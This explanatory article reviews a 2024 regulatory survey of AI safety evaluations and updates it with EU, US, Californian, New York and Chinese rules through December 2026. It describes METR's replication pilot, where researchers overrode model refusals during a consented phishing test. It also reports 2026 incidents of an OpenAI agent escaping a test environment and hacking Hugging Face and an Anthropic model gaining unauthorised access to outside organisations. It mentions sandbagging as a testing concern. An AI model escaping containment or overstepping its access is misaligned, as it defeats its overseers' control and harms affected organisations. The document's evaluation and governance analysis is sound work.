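# Elliot McKernon and Deric Cheng's 2024 review of legal requirements for AI risk assessments and evaluations

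## What is the review, and what does it count as an evaluation?

*AI Safety Evaluations: A Regulatory Review* surveys what governments made AI developers do, as of early 2024, to find out whether their models were dangerous. It covers the United States, the European Union, China and the United Kingdom. Elliot McKernon and Deric Cheng wrote it for Convergence Analysis, a non-profit that studies how to reduce existential risk from AI, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term future. McKernon is a writer-researcher with a doctorate in mathematics, and Cheng, a former software engineer, led the organisation's governance research.

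McKernon posted the review on the forum LessWrong on 19 March 2024. It was the second post in a planned series of about ten, and followed a post on the reporting of AI incidents published eight days earlier. The series was a primer for policymakers, researchers and anyone else who wanted an overview. Each post gave some background on one topic, covered each government in turn and closed with a short analysis. McKernon and Cheng read the laws, or other people's summaries of them, and described what they found. In May 2024, Cheng and McKernon (2024) combined the series into a single report, *2024 State of the AI Regulatory Landscape*, with a lightly revised version of the review as the second of its nine chapters. Convergence Analysis announced the report with a warning that it would gradually go out of date.

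### Safety, capability and alignment

Many industries already have to carry out risk assessments. A risk assessment is any structured judgement, by whatever method, of what harm a product could do and how likely that harm is. An evaluation, or "eval", is a narrower kind of exercise that tests an AI model in a controlled setting to measure what it can do or tends to do. McKernon and Cheng's main descriptive claim is that the major laws often required risk assessments of some kind but made little use of AI-specific evaluations.

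McKernon and Cheng list three things that people want to evaluate. Safety is how likely a model is to cause harm. Testers often probe it by red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make the model behave dangerously or in ways its developer did not intend. Capability is how powerful the model is, and developers usually measure it with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks that give a score. The review's example is Google's announcement of Gemini, which compared Gemini Ultra's scores with those of OpenAI's GPT-4. Alignment is whether the model's goals match those of its users and of humanity.

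McKernon and Cheng distinguish capability from alignment with two questions, "What can the AI do?" and "What would the AI do?" If a model could write a convincing fraudulent email but refuses when asked, a capability test should record the ability and an alignment test should record the refusal. Which result matters more depends on the threat. If criminals can talk the model out of refusing, or steal it and retrain it, the ability is what counts. If the worry is that the model will do damage on its own initiative, its tendencies count as well. Safety depends on both capability and alignment, so it isn't really a third property, and a good score on one kind of test can't replace the other test.

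Advanced AI is also harder to assess than most products because it has no single use. McKernon and Cheng point out that one person can use GPT-4 to write an essay while another might try to get it to give instructions for a biological weapon. The field had not settled its vocabulary by 2024. For example, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, used "audits" for in-depth safety evaluations.

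### Four duties a law can impose

McKernon and Cheng complain that many rules leave it unclear which assessments developers must carry out, who should do them and how much risk is acceptable. They still discuss "risk assessments and evaluations" more or less as one subject. That hides some large differences in what a law can demand of a developer:

- A duty to assess risk. The developer must work out what harm its model could do. It picks the method, and it may decide that no test is necessary.
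- A duty to run a named test. The law, or a standard attached to it, fixes what the developer must measure and how.
- A duty to report results. The developer must tell a regulator or the public what its tests found. If no other rule makes it test anything, it may have very little to tell.
- A duty to pass before release. The developer must keep the model off the market until the results clear a set bar.

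Drug regulation, which the review uses as a comparison, combines all of these. A company has to run clinical trials and show that its drug is safe and effective before it can sell it. An AI law might contain only the duties to assess and to report. Regulators would then receive a lot of documentation, but even an alarming test result would not by itself stop a release. A duty to pass is much harder to write into law, because somebody has to decide in advance which result is too dangerous and trust the test enough to block a product based on it. According to the review, many AI safety advocates want this duty, which would prohibit releasing a model until the developer has robustly shown that it is safe.

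Cheng and McKernon make nearly the same distinction in the May report's chapter on government registries of AI models. They list benchmark results, a description of possible hazards and a certificate of having passed a safety assessment as separate items that a government might request for its registry. They did not apply this idea in the chapter on evaluations.

### The METR pilot

The review works through one evaluation in detail, a 2023 pilot by METR, a research non-profit that designs safety tests. In *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023) wanted to know how close AI agents were to "autonomous replication and adaptation", meaning the ability to make money, buy computing power with it, install themselves on new machines and change course when a plan failed. They did not require the agent to escape from its developer, because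 they wanted a threshold that would still be meaningful if a theft or leak put a copy of the model outside the developer's control.

Each agent in this experiment was a language model connected to a "scaffolding" program, ordinary software that let the model act on a computer. The program gave the model a goal and a list of possible actions. The model could reason in writing before choosing an action, such as running a command or opening a web page. The program carried out the action, added the outcome to the model's input and prompted the model for the next step. The team built four agents this way, three on versions of GPT-4 and one on Claude, and gave each the same 12 tasks. A human graded every attempt as complete, partially complete or not complete.

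The team deliberately chose 12 tasks that were easier than replicating in the real world. An agent that can replicate in the real world should therefore complete most or all of them, and an agent that fails most of them is probably far from being able to replicate.

The four agents completed the task in 9 of 48 attempts. All four found a password stored in a file system. The other successes came from three tasks: making a phone call through an online service, listing the BBC's most-read articles and looking up an election figure on Wikipedia. No agent completed any of the other eight tasks, which ranged from setting up a Bitcoin wallet to retraining a small language model to handle longer texts.

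One of the hardest tasks was to steal a particular student's Harvard login details with a phishing email. (The student had consented, and the overseers would have intercepted any message.) One GPT-4 agent took more than a hundred actions. It researched a different person with the same name and drafted an email based on that person's interests. It then tried to build a fake login page by summarising what the real page looked like and writing new code from the summary, rather than by copying the page's code, as McKernon and Cheng write. The result was unconvincing. The agent then tried to sign up with two web hosts under a made-up email address. It gave up on the first when it met a security check, and on the second it got stuck clicking the wrong part of the page. The other three agents failed earlier or in other ways.

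In the pilot, the models often refused to continue, ten times in the phishing attempt alone, or about 6% of the agent's actions. A human overseer then replaced the refusal with a sentence in which the model agreed to make a plan, and let it continue. Kinniment and colleagues did this because they were testing ability, not inclination. The review omits this detail, although it bears on the review's distinction between "can" and "would". As a test of capability alone, the pilot supports a conclusion about safety only with the further argument that an agent that cannot replicate itself cannot do harm by replicating.

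The team concluded that its four agents were "far from capable" of autonomous replication. This conclusion covered only those agents, not what someone could build from the same models with better scaffolding or further training. The results already hinted that further training could make a difference. The released version of GPT-4, which OpenAI had trained further to be helpful and harmless, completed a few more tasks than an earlier version, although nobody had trained it for anything like replication. The team also did not think its tests gave good assurance about the next generation of models unless developers also ran tests partway through training.

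McKernon and Cheng report most of this caution fairly. It matters most for a rule that a model must pass evaluations before release. An agent's failure at a dangerous task shows only what one team could get out of the model with moderate effort, and a regulator would be relying on the assumption that nobody else would get more out of it.

All of this is now out of date. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites METR's November 2026 update as showing that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

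### The 2023 expert survey

The review cites a survey by the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, to show that experts support evaluations. In *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) invited 92 people to take part in April and May 2023, and 51 answered. About half worked at "AGI labs", the survey's term for companies such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic that aim to build AI at or above human level across a wide range of tasks. Most of the rest came from universities, think tanks and non-profits. The respondents rated 50 statements about what AGI labs should do, from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

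McKernon and Cheng quote a figure of 98%, the share of respondents (50 of 51) who somewhat or strongly agreed that the companies should assess risks before release, test for dangerous capabilities, commission outside audits of their models, restrict how people use those models, and bring in external red teams. Nobody disagreed with testing for dangerous capabilities.

This is strong support for testing in principle, but much weaker evidence about law. The statements were broad. One said that companies should "run evaluations to assess their models' dangerous capabilities", without naming a test, a deadline or an unacceptable result. Schuett and colleagues suspected that the abstract wording had increased agreement. They had also picked the experts by hand, and acknowledged a likely bias towards people they already knew.

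The questions were also about what companies should do, not what governments should force them to do. Support was lower for practices that involved the state. Testing for dangerous capabilities averaged 1.9 on the scale, compared with 1.1 for registering large training runs with a state body and 0.9 for notifying a state body before releasing a powerful model. Company respondents averaged 0.5 on that last item, though the groups were too small for the gap to be statistically significant. Nearly all respondents wanted testing, but they did not necessarily think that good tests were ready. When the researchers held a workshop on obstacles to best practices, participants mentioned, among other things, a lack of suitable criteria for audits and dangerous-capability tests.

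### The judgement, and what changed by May

McKernon and Cheng conclude that adequate tests of the safety of advanced AI do not yet exist, so legislators cannot require AI companies to use any specific test. They argue that regulatory agencies have too little staff, money and expertise to develop good tests themselves, and that nearly all the meaningful research on safety evaluations happens inside AI companies, which have a conflict of interest. They therefore think independent assessors need to emerge within five years, by about 2029.

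The authors kept all four steps in the May report and left their account of the laws almost unchanged. Their edits are small and mostly make the text more careful. In March they wrote that AI models "pursue goals", and called this a unique feature among regulated products. In May they wrote that models can display "goal-directed behaviours", which describes how models act without claiming that they have goals. They also stopped describing benchmarks as "already well-developed" and instead said they were widely used "despite recent criticism".

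The last change is in the number of outside testers. In March the authors thought METR was arguably the only reputable third party auditing the most advanced models for safety problems other than misalignment. By May Cheng and McKernon counted "very few", and named METR and Apollo Research as the two most prominent.

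## What does the EU AI Act require, and did the review describe it correctly?

The EU's AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) ranks AI systems by how risky their use is and general-purpose AI models mainly by how capable they are. An AI system is a product with a purpose, such as software that sorts job applications, while a general-purpose model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, can do many things. McKernon and Cheng merge the separate assessments that the Act requires for high-risk systems and for the most capable models.

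According to the review, which Convergence Analysis published, the Act requires both high-risk systems and powerful general-purpose models to pass a third-party "conformity assessment" before release. The review also claims that developers that don't comply will "be fined at least €20 million". The final Act contradicts all three claims, and out-of-date drafts explain only some of the discrepancies.

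### Which drafts the review describes

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the Act in April 2021. The Council of the EU, where national governments sit, agreed its version in December 2022, and the European Parliament agreed its own in June 2023. Negotiators reached a deal in December 2023, and a nearly final text was circulating by late January 2024. The Parliament approved the Act on 13 March 2024, six days before McKernon posted the review. The Council formally approved it on 21 May, and it entered into force on 1 August. It was therefore still fair to call the Act a draft in March, although negotiations had ended.

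The article numbers in the review match several different texts:

| Number in the review | Text it matches | Subject | Final Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 4b | Council, December 2022 | Duties for general-purpose AI | Articles 51 to 55, with different duties |
| Article 65 | Every draft since 2021 | National authorities check systems that present a risk | Article 79 |
| Article 68j | Compromise text, January 2024 | The AI Office evaluates general-purpose models | Article 92 |
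| "Article 60h" | Parliament, June 2023 | Lack of expertise in assessing models | No counterpart |

"Article 60h" is a recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs that come before a law's articles and create no duties of their own. By January 2024, 4b was an unrelated article on AI literacy, so McKernon and Cheng can't have taken both 4b and 68j from the same draft, and no institution ever proposed the combination they describe.

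McKernon and Cheng described Article 68j of the draft Act correctly. They wrote that the AI Office, the Commission's unit for AI, could evaluate general-purpose models itself or through independent experts, and that a later implementing act would supply the details. Both provisions are in Article 92 of the final Act.

### Who assesses a high-risk system

According to the European Commission's *AI Act* overview, the high-risk uses include scoring exams, sorting CVs, credit scoring and remote biometric identification, as well as safety components of products such as surgical robots. The company that develops a system and puts it on the market, which the Act calls the provider, must meet requirements on risk management, data, documentation, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. A conformity assessment is the procedure for showing that the provider has met them.

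There are two main routes for conformity assessment. Under Annex VI, "internal control", the provider does the whole assessment itself, with nobody outside the company taking part. According to SpringLex's *Annex VI Conformity assessment procedure based on internal control* (2024), the provider checks that its quality management system meets the Act's rules, examines its technical documentation against the requirements, and verifies that its design process and its monitoring after release match that documentation. The annex doesn't specify any test.

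Under Annex VII, a notified body carries out the conformity assessment. This is an outside organisation that an EU state has authorised to do such assessments. It examines the quality management system and the documentation, can run its own tests, and as a last resort can ask for access to the trained model. It then grants or refuses a certificate, and the AI system must pass before release.

The European Commission's *Article 43*, an official copy of the provision with a summary, shows which route applies:

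- Biometric systems. The provider can choose either route if it has fully applied harmonised standards, which are technical standards that EU bodies write to support a law, or the Commission's substitute for them. Otherwise it must use a notified body.
- The other seven areas in the Act's list of high-risk uses, which include education, employment, credit, policing and migration. The provider uses internal control. The procedure has no role for a notified body.
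- AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices. The provider follows the procedure in that product's own law, with the AI requirements added. This often involves a notified body.

A company that sells CV-sorting software therefore assesses its own product. McKernon and Cheng's claim that high-risk systems must undergo third-party assessment was wrong about the drafts as well as the final Act, since the Commission's 2021 proposal already divided the cases in nearly the same way. The claim is also hard to reconcile with their previous sentence, which says that developers may "self-assess and self-certify". The Commission can later extend Annex VII to the seven other areas if it finds that self-assessment doesn't work and that notified bodies have enough capacity.

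No provider has to do any of this yet. In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act to delay the high-risk rules. They now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026 for the listed uses, and on 2 August 2028 instead of August 2027 for products. The lawmakers said they delayed the rules because the technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up the authorities. Systems already on the market on those dates stay exempt unless their design changes significantly, but systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

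The amendment also slightly narrows the role of notified bodies by clarifying that a manufacturer doesn't need one merely because its product contains high-risk AI. If the law covering the product allows self-assessment for companies that apply harmonised standards, the manufacturer can still assess its own product by applying standards that also cover the AI requirements.

### What the most capable models must do

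Powerful general-purpose models don't go through a conformity assessment. Article 51 creates a class of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", meaning a risk specific to the most advanced capabilities that could have a significant effect across the EU, for example on public health or security. The Act presumes that a model belongs to this class if training it took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold, using criteria such as its benchmark results and number of users.

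Suppose a developer plans a model with 400 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, and intends to train it on 15 trillion tokens, or fragments of text. A common approximation multiplies parameters by tokens by six. Processing one token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. The total is:

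6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 operations

This is 3.6 times the EU threshold of 10^25, but below the 10^26 threshold in the 2023 US executive order. Training would pass the EU threshold after about 4.2 trillion tokens, a little more than a quarter of the way through. But the developer can calculate this before training starts, and Article 52 requires it to notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that the model will pass the threshold. The developer can argue that its model is an exception because it poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can reject that argument.

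If the model stays in the class, Article 55 imposes four duties. The provider must:

- evaluate the model with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", which includes adversarial testing, the Act's term for red-teaming
- assess and mitigate systemic risks that could come from developing, releasing or using the model
- track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay
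- protect the model and the hardware it runs on against cyberattacks and theft.

The provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk must also meet the duties that apply to all general-purpose models, such as keeping technical documentation. It doesn't need a certificate or the Commission's approval before releasing the model. Article 55 requires testing in general terms but doesn't specify any tests or set a result that would keep a model off the market.

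McKernon and Cheng's claim about these models is partly left over from an earlier draft of the Act. The Council's Article 4b would have required a conformity assessment for general-purpose systems that could serve high-risk uses, however powerful the model. Even then, the provider would have carried out the assessment itself, by internal control. The December 2023 deal replaced this approach, so the claim was out of date when the review appeared. A developer like OpenAI could still face a third-party assessment in one case, if it built a high-risk biometric system on its own model. The system, but not the model alone, would need the assessment whenever Article 43 calls for a notified body, and the AI Office would oversee the system.

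### How the Code of Practice fills in Article 55

Article 55 is too general to follow as a procedure. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, gives providers a more detailed way to comply. Only its Safety and Security chapter deals with systemic risk. According to the European Commission's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page, that chapter concerns a "small number of providers of the most advanced models".

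A company that signs this chapter first writes a framework describing how it will manage systemic risk, and gives it to the AI Office. It then identifies the risks of each model. It must always consider four: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. It must also look for other risks, and write scenarios of how each risk could lead to harm.

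The Code next calls for evaluations that others could reproduce and that measure what they are supposed to measure. Testers must try hard to bring out the model's full abilities, with tools comparable to those a realistic attacker would have, and must guard against a model that deliberately underperforms. This goes beyond the moderate effort METR's team made in its 2023 pilot.

By default, the company must have qualified, independent outside evaluators test the model for each systemic risk, in addition to its own testing. It can skip outside testing in two cases. The first is when the model poses no more of that risk than an earlier model that the company knows well and has good reason to consider acceptably safe. The second is when the company has searched early, for example with an open call lasting 20 working days, and found no suitable evaluator. In that case, it must allow for the extra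 uncertainty when it judges the risk. The second exception could matter a lot if qualified evaluators are scarce, because some models would then be tested only by the companies that made them.

The company then compares its results with limits that it set in advance. If the risk is too high, it must add safeguards, restrict the model or hold it back. This comes close to requiring the model to pass a test before release, except that the company designs the test. Finally, it sends the AI Office a report on the model, normally by the time of release, with the evaluation results and its reasons for considering the risk acceptable. The deadlines for reporting serious incidents range from two days for a major disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some other harms.

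Most of the relevant providers have signed the Code, according to the European Commission, although Meta refused. Signing is voluntary, and a company can show compliance in another way. When the European Parliament and Council amended the Act, they noted that codes of practice "do not grant a presumption of conformity", so a signatory could follow the Code and still be found to have broken the law.

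### Fines

The Act sets maximum fines but no minimum. Article 99 allows fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover for prohibited practices, up to €15 million or 3% for most other breaches, including breaches of the high-risk rules, and up to €7.5 million or 1% for misleading the authorities. The maximum is the higher of the two figures for large companies and the lower for small companies. Article 101 caps fines for providers of general-purpose models at €15 million or 3%, whichever is higher.

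The review's "at least €20 million" probably comes from earlier drafts of the Act, which included a tier of fines of up to €20 million or 4% of turnover, whichever was higher. Under that tier, the *maximum* fine for a large company was at least €20 million, but the actual fine could be far smaller.

Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* calculates that 3% of turnover would be more than €9 billion for a company the size of Alphabet. It also gives a lower cap, 1% of turnover or €7.5 million, for developers that refuse to provide information or access to a model. That appears to be a mistake, since Article 101 puts both refusals under the same 3% cap as other breaches.

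### Enforcement up to December 2026

The duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission couldn't enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand information, get access to models to evaluate them, order a provider to reduce risks, and impose fines, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini explains in *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

Under Article 92, the AI Office can run its own evaluation for only two reasons: to judge whether a provider complies when the information it has requested is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks, particularly after a warning from the Act's panel of independent scientists (Future of Life Institute's copy of the provision, *Article 92*).

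McKernon and Cheng said that an implementing act was still to come. The European Commission issued it on 20 July 2026 as *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), and it entered into force on 10 August. The regulation lets the Commission request a model's source code, its weights (the parameters that training produced), access to the computers that host it, and every level of access that the provider's own employees have. The Commission can also make the provider switch off any logging that would record what the evaluators do, which makes it harder for the company to learn what the regulator is testing.

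The rules on experts address the conflict of interest that worried McKernon and Cheng. Before appointing an outside expert, the European Commission must consider whether the expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with any AI provider, or has had a contract with one in at least the previous 12 months. Such a contract doesn't automatically disqualify an expert, but it could still be a problem for organisations that test models under agreements with developers, and those organisations often have the most experience. The Commission can recruit through an open call or appoint members of the scientific panel directly, and a provider can object to the choice.

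The same regulation lets the Commission order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. It can do this if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and it has preliminary evidence that a provider has broken the law. This can stop a dangerous release only if the Commission acts in time, because the provider doesn't have to prove in advance that the model is safe.

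The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. Providers of models with systemic risk got extra questions about Article 55, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The requests went to more than 30 companies and were a preliminary step before any formal investigation, according to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026).

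By October the Commission was asking OpenAI and Anthropic about specific incidents. OpenAI's agent had escaped a test environment that summer and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The AI Office had found the companies' voluntary documents insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises Euronews reporting.

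It isn't certain that the Act covers models that escape during testing, a question raised in Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). The definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market, which suggests the Act may not cover them. But Article 55 requires providers to assess risks from a model's *development* as well as its use, which would make little sense if nothing before release counted. The companies' position is weaker if the model involved was already on the market.

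In November the Commission sent both companies further questions. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, it asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had since changed in their risk assessment and security. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. Uuk describes an open letter in which three civil society groups and researchers including Stuart Russell call on the Commission to use all its powers, from evaluations to removing models from the market. The signatories object that the strictest duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and want the EU to be able to check claims about compute and test results.

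According to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, the Commission was still assessing the two companies' replies as of 6 December, and formal investigations could open before the end of the month.

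## What did the United States and China make developers report?

In early 2024, the United States and China both required AI developers to send information to the government. Convergence Analysis's review found no public test in either country that a model had to pass. This was correct for the United States, but a standards committee in China had released detailed tests with pass marks a few weeks before McKernon posted the review.

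### Biden's executive order

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. Executive orders instruct federal agencies rather than companies, so Section 4.2(a)(i) gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports from AI companies. The legal basis was the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over private industry for national defence.

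The duty applied to companies that were developing, or intended to develop, "dual-use foundation models". The order, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), defined these as general models with at least tens of billions of parameters that performed well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Such tasks included helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards against these uses.

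It is hard to know whether a model fits this definition without testing it, so the order used training compute until the Commerce Department set its own technical conditions. The duty covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if they were trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA.

Companies had to keep the government informed about:

- their current and planned training, and how they protected it against sophisticated attackers
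- who held the model's weights, and how they secured them
- how the model performed in red-teaming based on guidelines from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and what the company had done to make it safer.

The Commerce Department had 90 days to start requiring reports, but NIST had 270 days to write its guidelines. Until the guidelines existed, companies had to share the results of any red-teaming they had done on four dangers: making biological weapons easier for non-state groups to obtain, finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, using software to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication.

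The wording required developers to report test results but not to run tests. The interim rule covered testing that "the company has conducted", so a company that had done none had no results to send. NIST's guidelines were supposed to "enable" developers to red-team their models, but the section did not order them to. The demand for results based on official guidelines arguably assumes that companies will run the tests, but even on that reading, no result would have kept a model off the market.

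McKernon and Cheng correctly describe this part of the order as a requirement to share red-team results, but their chapter on evaluations omits the compute threshold that determined whether the requirement applied to anyone. They give the threshold in the May report's chapter on registries and note that no existing model reached it. They put GPT-4 at about 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold, and expected the rules to have no effect until the next generation of models arrived in 2024 or 2025. (Companies could have owed reports slightly earlier, because the order also required reports on planned training.) Someone who read only the chapter on evaluations could easily think that the government was already entitled to test results for GPT-4.

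The review's other main American source is the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, which the White House published in October 2022. McKernon and Cheng call it "the bill" and write that it "required" evaluations for discrimination, which makes it sound like legislation, though they acknowledge in the May report's opening chapter that it was not binding. The Blueprint went further on testing than the executive order did. It recommended that developers test systems under realistic conditions before release, compare them with human performance, and let outsiders such as journalists and researchers evaluate them. It also recognised that test results might mean a system should not be released, but it didn't specify when.

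### From revocation to voluntary testing

In September 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule that would have required companies to report every quarter on training runs above 10^26 operations (*Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models and Computing Clusters*). The department hadn't finalised the rule when President Donald Trump returned to office on 20 January 2025 and revoked Biden's order the same day through Executive Order 14148 (Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*). Trump called the requirement to submit safety tests overly burdensome and bad for innovation, according to CIO Dive.

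The administration partly changed its approach in 2026. In April, Anthropic announced it was limiting the release of its Mythos Preview model because the model could find and exploit security flaws in software. This alarmed federal officials, according to NHPR's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026), and on 2 June Trump signed Executive Order 14409.

The new order tells agencies to develop classified benchmarks for AI models' cyber capabilities. A model that reaches a certain level becomes a "covered frontier model". Developers can then choose to give the government access to it before release, according to JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models*. The access can last up to 30 days, according to Transformer's *Trump’s AI executive order was inevitable*. An earlier draft allowed up to 90 days, which technology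 executives and some of Trump's advisers thought was too long.

Unlike Biden's order, this scheme includes a government test, but it covers only cyber capabilities. Biden's order also covered biological weapons, influence on events and self-replication. A high score leads to cooperation with the government, and the order behind the scheme expressly rules out using the testing framework to create mandatory licensing or clearance before release. The law firm Paul, Weiss points out that the government might never publish the benchmarks, because they are classified. Outside researchers would then be unable to judge whether the tests are any good.

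As of December 2026, no general federal law requires developers to test their most capable models. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) compares three major proposals from members of Congress: Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, and the SAFE AI Act, which is still a discussion draft. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, let the government block dangerous models, and leave stronger state laws in place. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties.

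### California and New York

The binding American rules come from the states. California's governor signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025).

SB 53 has the same 10^26 threshold as Biden's order, but also counts compute used for later fine-tuning. Its main duties apply only to "large frontier developers", companies that have trained or started training a model above the threshold and that, together with their affiliates, had revenues above $500 million in the previous year.

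These companies must assess "catastrophic risk". The statute's text, AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025 (Artificial intelligence models* (2025), defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control.

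A large developer must publish a framework that describes how it assesses whether a model's capabilities could pose such a risk, and how it uses that assessment when deciding whether to release the model. When it releases a new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results. It must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of risks from using its models internally, normally every three months. These internal assessments matter because a model can be dangerous while only the company is using it.

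SB 53 therefore requires developers to assess and report, but lets them choose the tests and decide what level of risk is acceptable. It doesn't require an outside audit. The framework has to cover the company's approach to using third parties, and the summary has to disclose how far third-party evaluators were involved, but a developer could comply without involving any.

SB 53 goes beyond disclosure in one way, by requiring a company to comply with its own framework. If the framework rules out releasing a model that crosses some danger threshold, releasing it anyway would break the law and could bring a civil penalty. This comes close to a duty to pass a test before release, but only for companies that choose to make such a commitment. A company can also weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

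New York's RAISE Act is similar. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December 2025 and signed amendments on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Hochul had objected that the original bill's obligations were broad and not specific enough. The amendments, which the New York State Senate publishes in full, replaced the act's main article.

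The new version follows California's law closely and lets New York's Department of Financial Services write and enforce detailed rules (Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). The thresholds are again 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue. Large developers must send confidential quarterly summaries of their internal assessments of catastrophic risk. They have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California (PolicyRisk's *New York S 8828*). The department could use its rulemaking power to ask for more detail about tests than California does.

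These two laws are typical of what states have passed. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state bills up to June 2026, found that the most demanding proposals failed, while more modest ones that matched existing industry practice became law. Even the modest laws might not last. On 11 December 2025, Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that get in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025).

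### China's registry and security assessments

China started collecting information from developers before the United States did. Its 2021 rules on recommendation algorithms created a national registry, run by the country's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China. The registry covers algorithms with "public opinion properties" or the ability to mobilise people, which originally meant systems such as video recommenders. A provider has to register within ten days of launch by entering basic facts, such as its name and the algorithm's purpose, and uploading a security self-assessment as a PDF. The public can see some of the basic facts but not the self-assessment.

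China extended the registry to synthetic media in 2022 and to generative AI in 2023. Article 17 of the 2023 Interim Measures for generative AI requires a provider whose public service could shape opinion or mobilise people to carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the registry. Services that an organisation uses only internally are exempt.

McKernon and Cheng's account of this is confusing. They write that the Interim Measures "don't include risk assessments or evaluations of AI models", and then that there are mandatory "security assessments" whose content and standards they couldn't discover. In support, they quote a Carnegie Endowment article that says "we do not know exactly" what the self-assessment must contain. But that article was published in December 2022, seven months before China issued the Interim Measures. It fairly described the registry's PDFs, but it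 couldn't have covered the newer assessment for generative AI.

Information on that assessment was already public in *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), or TC260-003, from TC260, the committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards. The final text is dated 29 February 2024. According to SESEC, a European project that monitors Chinese standards, TC260 officially unveiled the document on 4 March, 15 days before McKernon posted the review. SESEC describes it as a clear standard for the security assessment in Article 17.

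Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) translated a draft of the Chinese document, TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Feedback)* (2023), in autumn 2023. CSET dated its translation of the final version 4 April 2024. McKernon and Cheng could easily have missed the final version when it was two weeks old, but the report chapter appeared in May and still said that they had been unable to discover the content.

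### How the Chinese tests work

TC260-003 lists 31 risks in five groups:

- eight kinds of content that violate "socialist core values", including incitement to overthrow the socialist system, promotion of terrorism, pornography and false information
- nine kinds of discrimination, for example by ethnicity, gender or age
- five commercial violations, such as infringing intellectual property
- seven violations of other people's rights, such as defamation and invasion of privacy
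- two kinds of inaccurate or unreliable content in sensitive services such as medical information.

The provider builds a bank of at least 2,000 questions to test whether its model produces such content. The bank should include at least 50 questions for each of the 17 risks in the first two groups and at least 20 for each of the others. The provider also builds two banks of at least 500 questions each, one of questions the model should refuse to answer and one of questions it should answer. The second has to include questions about China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs", so a model can't pass by refusing to discuss politics.

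The provider then draws random samples from its training data and its question banks:

| What the provider checks | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, by hand | 4,000 items | At least 96% free of the 31 risks |
| Training data, with software | 10% of all data | At least 98% free of the 31 risks |
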